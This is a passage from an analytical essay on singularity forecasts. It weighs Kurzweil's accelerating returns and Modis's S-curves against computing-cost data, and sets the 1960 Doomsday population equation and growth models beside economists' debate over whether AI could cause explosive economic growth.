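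Spending on AI chips has followed Sandberg's version more closely than Kurzweil's. According to *Chip performance per dollar*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, buyers spent about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Most of this increase followed the success of ChatGPT, so progress was attracting money. So far, this has not led to runaway growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

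### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's best-known statement of the law is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The chapter reproduced by The Kurzweil Library derives this from a rate of progress that doubles every decade.

The total depends on how one counts. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240. The sum is 20,460. But the rate only reaches those levels at the end of each decade. If it rises continuously, the progress made t years after 2000 is

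P = 14.43·(2^(t/10) − 1)

which comes to about 14,800 years by 2100. Kurzweil's figure is therefore too high by more than a third on his own assumptions. His comparison with the twentieth century survives, because the same change in method reduces that century from 20 years of progress to about 14, and the ratio between the two centuries stays at 1,024.

However, a "year of progress" has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil bases the ten-year doubling on how fast people adopt fundamentally new methods, so someone has to judge which methods qualify. The arithmetic starts from his assumption that progress doubles every decade, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

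Kurzweil also wrote that the world would make 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 in the seven years after that. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continued the sequence by halving the time at each step. After about 27 years, a twentieth century's worth of change would take place in roughly eight hours, which Bess calls a palpable absurdity.

| Each further 20 years of progress | Time needed if each step halves | Time needed if the rate doubles every decade |
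|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| 2nd | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3rd | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4th | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| 15th | about 8 hours | about 11 months |
| Total for all 15 | 28 years | 44 years |

If each step takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic and the steps never total more than 28 years, however many there are. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps shrink much more slowly. The hundredth takes about a hundredth of 14.4 years, and the thousandth about a thousandth. Their sum has no limit, so the schedule can continue indefinitely. Bess was right that the published sequence looked absurd if continued, but Kurzweil's assumption doesn't produce that sequence.

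Under the law of accelerating returns, a twentieth century's worth of progress would take about a week by 2100 and eight hours by the 2140s. Kurzweil accepts this pace because he expects scientists to be machines by then. He imagines a thousand of them, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. Clinical trials and new factories would still take time, however. Bess also points out that exponential growth in the real world stops. A nuclear chain reaction keeps doubling for a fraction of a second, until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. Kurzweil agrees that growth must eventually stop, but he puts the limits a century or two away.

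### What a dollar of computing has bought since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of calculation from clerks working by hand in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. He rated every device by how many standard operations it performed per second and included operating costs as well as the purchase price. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

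Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022. They gave separate figures for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI.

The table below turns these findings into doubling times and adds Epoch AI's figure for AI chips. Nordhaus's results supply the rows up to 2006, and Coyle and Hampton's supply the CPU and GPU rows. The last column comes from the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his own data, in which the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

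10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11)

with x standing for the number of centuries since 1900.

| Period and machine | Years for computing per dollar to double | Years in the middle of the period, by Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–15, CPUs | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2006–15, GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
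| 2015–22, CPUs | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2015–22, GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–25, AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and the later researchers priced chips. The figure of 21 years for CPUs is an average of four tests, and on one of them computing became more expensive. On the test that best reflects modern processors, which handle many whole-number tasks at once, the doubling time was about six years.

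The doubling time in computing did not shrink steadily. Nordhaus found almost no fall in the price of computing before 1945, though he warns that his early figures could contain large errors. Progress then jumped in the mid-1940s, slowed for decades, jumped again around 1985, and slowed once more. On a logarithmic scale, a smooth curve fitted to the whole record bends upwards, mainly because the nearly flat period comes first. The years since 1945 alone show roughly exponential growth, with faster and slower periods.

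MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts the cost of ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of 1946, at $7 million in 2024 money and its speed at about 500 calculations a second. Comparing ENIAC with the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, with both handling numbers of similar length, implies that speed per dollar doubled about every 1.6 years for almost 80 years. Epoch AI's recent figure of 1.7 years is close to that average. Both figures are rough, since Epoch AI uses chips' peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

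By 2023, without the predicted acceleration, computing had fallen far short of Kurzweil's forecast. His formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on his forecasts, notes that the true figure was about a hundred times lower, even in his own data. In 2024 Kurzweil credited a Google computer with 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, which supports this estimate.

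Others think the same record shows that the forecast has held. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds AMD's RX 7600 graphics chip to Kurzweil's chart and describes the trend as continuing essentially unabated through 2023. The exponential growth has continued, as the post claims, but the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil added to it has not. AMD launched the chip at $269 with a peak speed of about 22 trillion calculations a second. That is 8 × 10^13 calculations a second for $1,000, again less than a hundredth of what the formula predicts. The chart covers more than twenty powers of ten, so a hundredfold gap is easy to overlook.

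Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, along with their costs. Over long enough periods, all of these seemed to improve faster than exponentially. The researchers tried some formulas that reach infinity at a finite date and others that do not, and could not tell which kind was right.

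In 2013 Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy as well as electronics. Costs usually fell roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, forecast best by a small margin. Moore's law did almost as well, because production tends to grow exponentially. These results support Kurzweil's idea that progress attracts resources which bring more progress. They give less support to the idea of universal acceleration, since most of these technologies fitted a steady exponential well.

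Hardware prices also leave out improvements in software. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on demanding AI tests has been falling five- to tenfold a year, halving every four or five months. Better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces such as competition all contribute. These are probably the best figures for defending the law today, but they cover only a few years. They also measure how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, while the most capable models have often cost more to run than their predecessors.

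### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

Modis rejects the singularity mainly because he thinks all natural growth follows S-curves. He calculated that an S-curve and the matching exponential differ by 15 percent once growth reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. People should notice the difference by then, when only about a sevenfold increase remains before the ceiling.

Modis also argued that a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its eventual ceiling. In his examples of US oil production, Moore's law and world population, growth began to look dramatic at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. A process that is already transforming society should therefore have at most a 14-fold increase left, which he considers far too little for a singularity.

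Kurzweil replies that this objection confuses one computing method with the whole series. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another method to take over. Modis answers that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Italy's railways, for example, grew in three waves that together formed one S-curve.

Both can be right, since Kurzweil also expects a final ceiling. They disagree about how high it is, and the history of computing counts heavily against Modis. Computers were already changing offices, banks and factories in the 1980s. By Nordhaus's figures, the typical cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 345,000 between that decade and 2000 to 2006. A rule applied in the 1980s that allowed only another 14-fold improvement would have failed within a few years. Modis took his rule from processes that had levelled off or that he expected to level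 off soon, so its low ceilings are not surprising.

The switch from CPUs to GPUs is the best recent test of Kurzweil's third step. Until about 2004, a transistor used less power as it shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. When this ended, processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks, and manufacturers began to put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. GPUs have many more cores. Coyle and Hampton's figures show the new method improving faster than the old one, as Kurzweil would expect.

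Kurzweil was wrong about which computing method would come next. In 2001 he thought it would obviously be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, but it was GPUs, which are still mostly flat silicon. Their price-performance grew exponentially between 2006 and 2022, but more slowly than that of ordinary computers had between 1985 and 2006. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that it doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

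Even since 2023, progress has come in bursts. Epoch AI found that AI-chip performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster might have concluded from the first period alone that the trend had ended, or from the second alone that it had accelerated.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to level off by the late 2020s, at less than eight times its 2012 level. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about three billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor, had 57 billion in 2021, so the forecast failed well before its deadline.

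He may still have been right that a slowdown was coming. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its 2024 successor, Blackwell, reaches 208 billion by joining two pieces with 104 billion each. Had Moore's law held, with transistor counts doubling every two years, one piece would have had 160 billion. Sustaining Moore's law has also required a growing number of researchers.

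Modis's internet forecast was worse. He wrote in 2012 that the rapid growth in internet use was over. He thought use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years. He expected another wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

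The decade of slow growth never came. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.5 billion people, or 68 percent of the world, were online in 2024. More than 90 percent of people in the United States and the EU now use the internet. Even if all of them did, nearly two-thirds of everyone else would be online too, about twice Modis's ceiling. Modis had seen that poorer countries lacked cables and computers, but cheap smartphones and mobile networks let hundreds of millions of people get online without either.

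Something similar happened to his oil example. He fitted an S-curve to the total amount of oil ever produced in the United States and showed it approaching a ceiling, which would require annual production to dwindle. Instead, production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024 because companies had learned to extract oil from shale, a clear example of Kurzweil's point about new methods.

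An S-curve worked better for AIDS in the United States. Using data up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited spread, Modis forecast that AIDS deaths would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the late 1990s. Their share stopped rising around 1995, close to that level, and then fell as effective drugs arrived. His method can evidently find a ceiling while the process stays the same, but it can't be used to predict an invention that changes the process, as the drugs did here and as new methods do in the cases he and Kurzweil disagree about.

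### How Kurzweil's forecasts turned out

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 2001 essay, he forecast that supercomputers would reach this capacity by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 reached it in 2013, three years late, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind.

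Kurzweil expected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In his 2005 book he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and moved the date to about 2020. Neither forecast came true. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip at the end of 2025 bought about 1.8 × 10^14 calculations per second, counting each eight-bit operation as one calculation. At the current pace, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 around 2037, when Kurzweil had expected that much to cost one cent. He also wrote in 2005 that 10^14 might be enough, and by that standard he was only a few years off. The forecast is hard to score because his 2005 estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100.

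Kurzweil thought such uncertainty hardly mattered, because a factor of 100 would shift the date by only about six years. That is correct for the doubling times he expected, but with a doubling every 1.7 years, the shift is more than eleven years.

The miss mattered less for AI than one might expect, because companies made up for the higher price by spending more. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, which is roughly 75,000 human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power. His model included growing expenditure, but most of his dates were for when a computer of a fixed price would match a brain, and few people now run the most capable AI on a computer they own.

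Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and its terms require two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to identify the machine. There are three years left. For decades most AI researchers considered his date much too early, so he deserves a good deal of credit.

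Progress in nanotechnology has been poor by comparison. In the chapter from The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil forecasts that manufacturing devices in the 2020s will make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Nobody has built anything close to this. 3D printers are only loosely similar at best, and they work with a limited range of materials. Kurzweil also expected medical robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030. His forecast about mapping the brain has already failed.

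One of Kurzweil's smaller forecasts shows how hard it can be to score his predictions. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. Highly effective weight-loss drugs arrived in the 2020s, but they work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's date was too early and he was wrong about the mechanism, though Watson's estimate may turn out to have been much too cautious.

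### What 34 volunteers made of his predictions for 2019

A forecaster's record can look good or bad depending on which predictions are selected. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore had volunteers grade every prediction in a chapter of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, he began with the predictions for 2009, splitting them into 172 statements that nine volunteers marked in random order. Their verdicts were about evenly divided between right and wrong, whereas Kurzweil had rated 86 percent of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct.

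Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* used 105 statements and grades from 34 people, 24 of whom graded every statement. Armstrong asked them to judge only whether each statement was accurate, ignoring how specific or obvious it was. He also asked them to disregard changes due to Covid-19, since the pandemic had made remote meetings and lessons common a year too late to count.

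| Mark | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Five statements were judged false by every volunteer who marked them, and none was unanimously judged true. The five concerned virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls, and included a prediction that people would often prefer virtual sex even with a partner nearby. The prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue had the best average mark. It was followed closely by the more impressive prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move.

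The assessment has some weaknesses. The volunteers were not a random sample, and several statements depended on the same mistake about virtual reality, so the 105 statements are not independent. Armstrong also had no comparable set of predictions by anyone else, and he suspected most people's would have been much worse.

Kurzweil argues that forecasters usually underestimate the distant future because they think in straight lines. His own errors were mostly overestimates, and the share of his predictions that were wrong rose from about half after ten years to about two-thirds after twenty. Any forecaster would do worse over a longer period, but overestimating the acceleration would also produce this pattern. Some readers of the results suggested that he was ten years early, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. Others thought that he expected everything to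 happen twice as fast as it does, in which case they should be true by 2039.

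## Hyperbolic growth in population and economic output

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day it was about 8.3 billion. The failed forecast still matters because population had grown roughly hyperbolically for a long time. The usual explanation for that growth also underlies the main economic argument that AI could make the economy grow explosively.

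### The Doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the curve that fitted them best. They arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before doomsday halves. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

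| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked good, or even too cautious. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year. It is now below 1 percent, whereas the formula required 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. The slowdown was hard to see in the totals because population had started slightly above the curve.

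The researchers gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. Even with doomsday at the latest date in that range, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020, so the forecast is still wrong. They also could not have known the exact day. According to the university's alumni association (UIAA, *Ingenious*, 2020), the formula was tongue-in-cheek and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

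Biologists usually expected a population to follow an S-curve, as fruit flies in a bottle do, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Technology had kept up with population for two thousand years, so they expected our descendants to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish.

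They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that is right, the population curve has an advantage over charts of milestones, which tend to end near the date they were drawn. But none of these rulers had a reliable estimate of world population, and the paper gives only the results of the calculations.

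### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would produce such a curve. His model, as Sandberg sets it out, has three parts. The first is an equation for output,

Y = Y₀·(A·L)^(1−α)

where L is the number of people, A is the level of technology, Y₀ is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Land is limited, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Kremer also assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any surplus into more children. Finally, he assumed that technology improves at the speed

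A′ = B·L·A

where B is a constant. Each person has the same small chance of a good idea, and existing technology makes further ideas easier. Ideas also differ from food in that people do not use them up. A thousand villages can use the same design for a plough as easily as one can.

If output per person is constant, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports (1−α)/α percent more people. With α at one-third, that is 2 percent. Combining this with the equation for technology gives

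L′ = [B·(1−α)/α]·L²

which is the growth law with φ equal to 2. Von Foerster's fitted curve corresponds to a φ of 2.01.

Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to population for most of history, as the model predicts. He also tested the model without ancient population estimates, by comparing parts of the world that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is suggestive, but there are very few cases, and Europe and Asia also had better crops and animals to domesticate.

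The loop broke because richer people stopped having more children. As fewer children died and more women had schooling and contraception, the average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Better technology therefore made people richer instead of more numerous. The peoplo-stat came about largely without the taxes and laws that von Foerster and his colleagues discussed, though China used severe coercion. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) describes this slowdown as the cancellation of the singularity.

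The hyperbola would have failed even if people had wanted large families. From about 2002 it required population growth of more than 4 percent a year, which is close to the fastest any national population has ever grown through births. Sandberg reports that Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist, removed the infinity from the model by accounting for the limited speed of human reproduction.

### One smooth curve or three eras?

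Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a series of separate eras. According to Sandberg, Hanson fitted three exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years. They seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and they fitted better than a hyperbola. In Hanson's account, growth is roughly steady within an era until new technology changes the structure of the economy. Growth then becomes one or two hundred times faster in less time than the old economy took to double.

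Another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson thought it might happen this century if each era lasts a similar number of doublings. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size or date of a third. The 6.3-year figure for the industrial era is also odd, because it implies growth of more than 11 percent a year. The world economy has taken between 15 and 25 years to double since 1950, so the fitted curve was approaching a growth rate that the economy never reached.

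Hanson's theory does fit the last 150 years better than a hyperbola. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived without changing that average. A steady growth rate is normal within one of Hanson's eras, but under hyperbolic growth the rate should have kept rising.

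In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known recent case for hyperbolic growth by fitting a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model included random shocks, so centuries of stalled growth would not contradict it. The median date at which projected output became infinite was 2047. Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent history suggests, not as a literal forecast.

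Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected the same year that much of the ancient data is little better than guesswork. Without it, one large rise in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explains the record about as well as a hyperbola does. A small calculation supports him. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 450 million in 1500, which are both common estimates. Estimates for the year 1 mostly fall between 170 and 300 million. If the true number was 170 million, average growth rose from about 0.04 percent a year before that date to 0.06 percent after it. If it was 300 million, growth *fell* from 0.04 to 0.03 percent. One uncertain number decides whether there was any acceleration at all in the 1,500 years before the modern era. (Von Foerster's formula puts it at only 95 million.)

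Garfinkel's objection weakens the claim that historical growth was hyperbolic, but it does not refute Kremer's mechanism. A feedback between people and ideas could have existed even if wars, plagues and bad records hide its effect.

### Multiplying machines instead of people

AI could restore the loop by allowing greater wealth to increase the number of workers again. If machines can do the work of people, including research, a richer economy can build more of them. The machines then produce more output and more ideas, which pay for still more machines. The loop would no longer depend on people deciding to have children, the step that failed in the twentieth century. It would also run faster, since chips take far less time to make than engineers take to raise.

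In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. If capital earns a third of income and the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only about 26 percent in a standard model. But if machines can do every job, doubling the machines doubles output. If such an economy produces output worth half its capital each year, reinvests 40 percent of that output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear, it grows by 15 percent a year.

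That growth is fast but still exponential. For hyperbolic growth, technology has to improve faster as the economy grows. In one model that Sandberg reviews, this can happen even with a fixed population if doubling both the existing technology and the capital used in research more than doubles the speed of progress. Whether real research meets that condition depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

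Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include that difficulty in their model, along with two feedback loops that counteract it: advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

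Other models also produce very high growth before machines can do everything. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that economists usually call growth "explosive" when it reaches about 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. In those simulations, growth passes 30 percent only when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

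These results depend heavily on how well abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and his co-authors give a threshold of only 13 percent of tasks. They acknowledge that the equation behind this figure assumes that slow human tasks do not hold back the rest, but they also find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

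### The tasks that stay slow

Economists who doubt that explosive growth will happen usually start from bottlenecks. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, however good the other parts were. Kremer used the accident as a model for economies, in which one poor component can waste the value of many good ones.

A related problem is the Baumol effect. When some goods become very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things that do not, such as healthcare, education and restaurant meals. Rapid progress in one sector therefore matters less and less to total growth. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that farming is already so productive that doubling its productivity again would barely affect GDP.

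Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put a number on this. Suppose that AI makes some set of tasks unlimited and free, and that these tasks now account for a share s of spending. Output then rises by the factor

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

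| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, output would rise less than fourfold even if AI made 95 percent of the economy unlimited. The calculation keeps the amount of other work fixed, so output would rise further if displaced office workers became carers and electricians. Even so, the table shows how much of the dispute depends on σ, which nobody can measure directly for an economy with human-level AI.

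In their full model, AI can also automate research. If automation continues at its historical pace across US business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks, which might include comforting a confused patient or running a kindergarten class.

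The slow forecast is less certain than its precise figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. A model fitted to the past also cannot show whether AI will resemble the average machine or the computer.

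Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once the last essential human tasks disappear, so the model allows for a machine that can do *anything* a person can do, including the slow tasks. The main question is therefore how long those essential tasks will last. Some may last because they need a skilled body, others because people want a human to do them.

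### Is the economy showing signs of a singularity?

If an explosion were coming, economic statistics should show some signs of it beforehand. William Nordhaus, who had traced the falling cost of computing, developed tests for such signs in a paper he first circulated in 2015. Productivity growth should speed up. Capital should receive a growing share of income as machines replace workers, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus thought the key question was how easily information could replace ordinary inputs, which is essentially the question about σ. He found that some of the shares were rising, but slowly, and that productivity growth was not accelerating, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

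Capital's share has risen since then. It was 33 percent of US business income in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023, according to the figures Jones and Tonetti use. The increase passes one of Nordhaus's tests, but most of it came before AI could do much office work, and greater market power for large firms could also have caused it.

TCS Daily (2005) reasoned from Kurzweil's law that productivity growth should double every decade, from 3.5 percent a year to 7 percent. US productivity instead grew by only about 1.5 percent a year over the following decade. Such tests can miss a sudden change, however. If bottlenecks hold growth down until machines can do almost everything, the statistics might look ordinary until shortly before growth accelerates sharply.

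The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, had already asked why rapid progress in computing did so little for the rest of the economy. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia by sea, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. He also noted that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier. People who work with computers can easily mistake progress in their own field for progress in general.

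Quiggin thought computers might keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case they would eventually contribute nothing to growth. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computers. He estimated that when communications became digital around 1990, the rate of technical progress in that field rose from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent.

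The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing. If a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy over 1 percent more computing, total spending on it rises and can take up a growing share of the economy. If they buy less than 1 percent more, its share shrinks. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth continues as before only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

Explosive growth requires a price elasticity of demand for computing that is well above 1 and stays there after people have found the obvious uses. If the elasticity were 1.1 and computing became 30 percent cheaper every year, spending on it would double only about every 19 years, not much faster than an economy growing at 3 percent a year.

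Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026, with a new introduction, as *The Singularity has been postponed*. In November he published it again and applied its question to AI, asking whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres as computation becomes massively cheaper. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents are developed. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work unchanged, and investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says nobody can be sure. Purchases of AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025 while computing became cheaper. This suggests that demand is very elastic, though buyers were acting on the revenue they expected, which they may have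 overestimated.

### A $300,000 disagreement

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most economists give figures near the bottom of this range, and many people at AI companies give much higher ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, tells people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

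Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

They argue that double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending on what machines produce, and firms would need enough customers to justify investing. Damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited, and automated research would have to make technology improve explosively. The last condition seems too strict, since a fully automated economy could grow by 15 percent a year just by building more of the same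 machines. The others are harder to dismiss. Automation may spread slowly, for example, because a hospital may take years to reorganise around a new model, even if a company can adopt it in an afternoon.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, which most people would consider an enormous change. At 16.6 percent, income rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Converting growth rates to income levels is a useful check on casual forecasts, though people in 1800 might have found today's incomes equally hard to believe.

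In August 2026 Ben Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from three people who expect faster growth. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the three win if US output per person rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. The odds imply a 20 percent chance that the three win, so someone could sensibly take their side while thinking it would probably lose.

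One of the three is the philosopher William MacAskill, whose paper with Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. He could be right and still lose the bet if factories, regulators and customers took longer to respond.

Charles Jones, whose work with Tonetti is the main source for the slow forecast, is more open to acceleration than that forecast suggests. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. A Chinese translation of the article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), includes his estimate that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the bottlenecks. It also includes his disclosure that he began paid work at Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article. Moll would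 win the bet if growth were 5 percent, but that rate would be more than twice the American average of the past 150 years.

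## The intelligence explosion and diminishing returns to research

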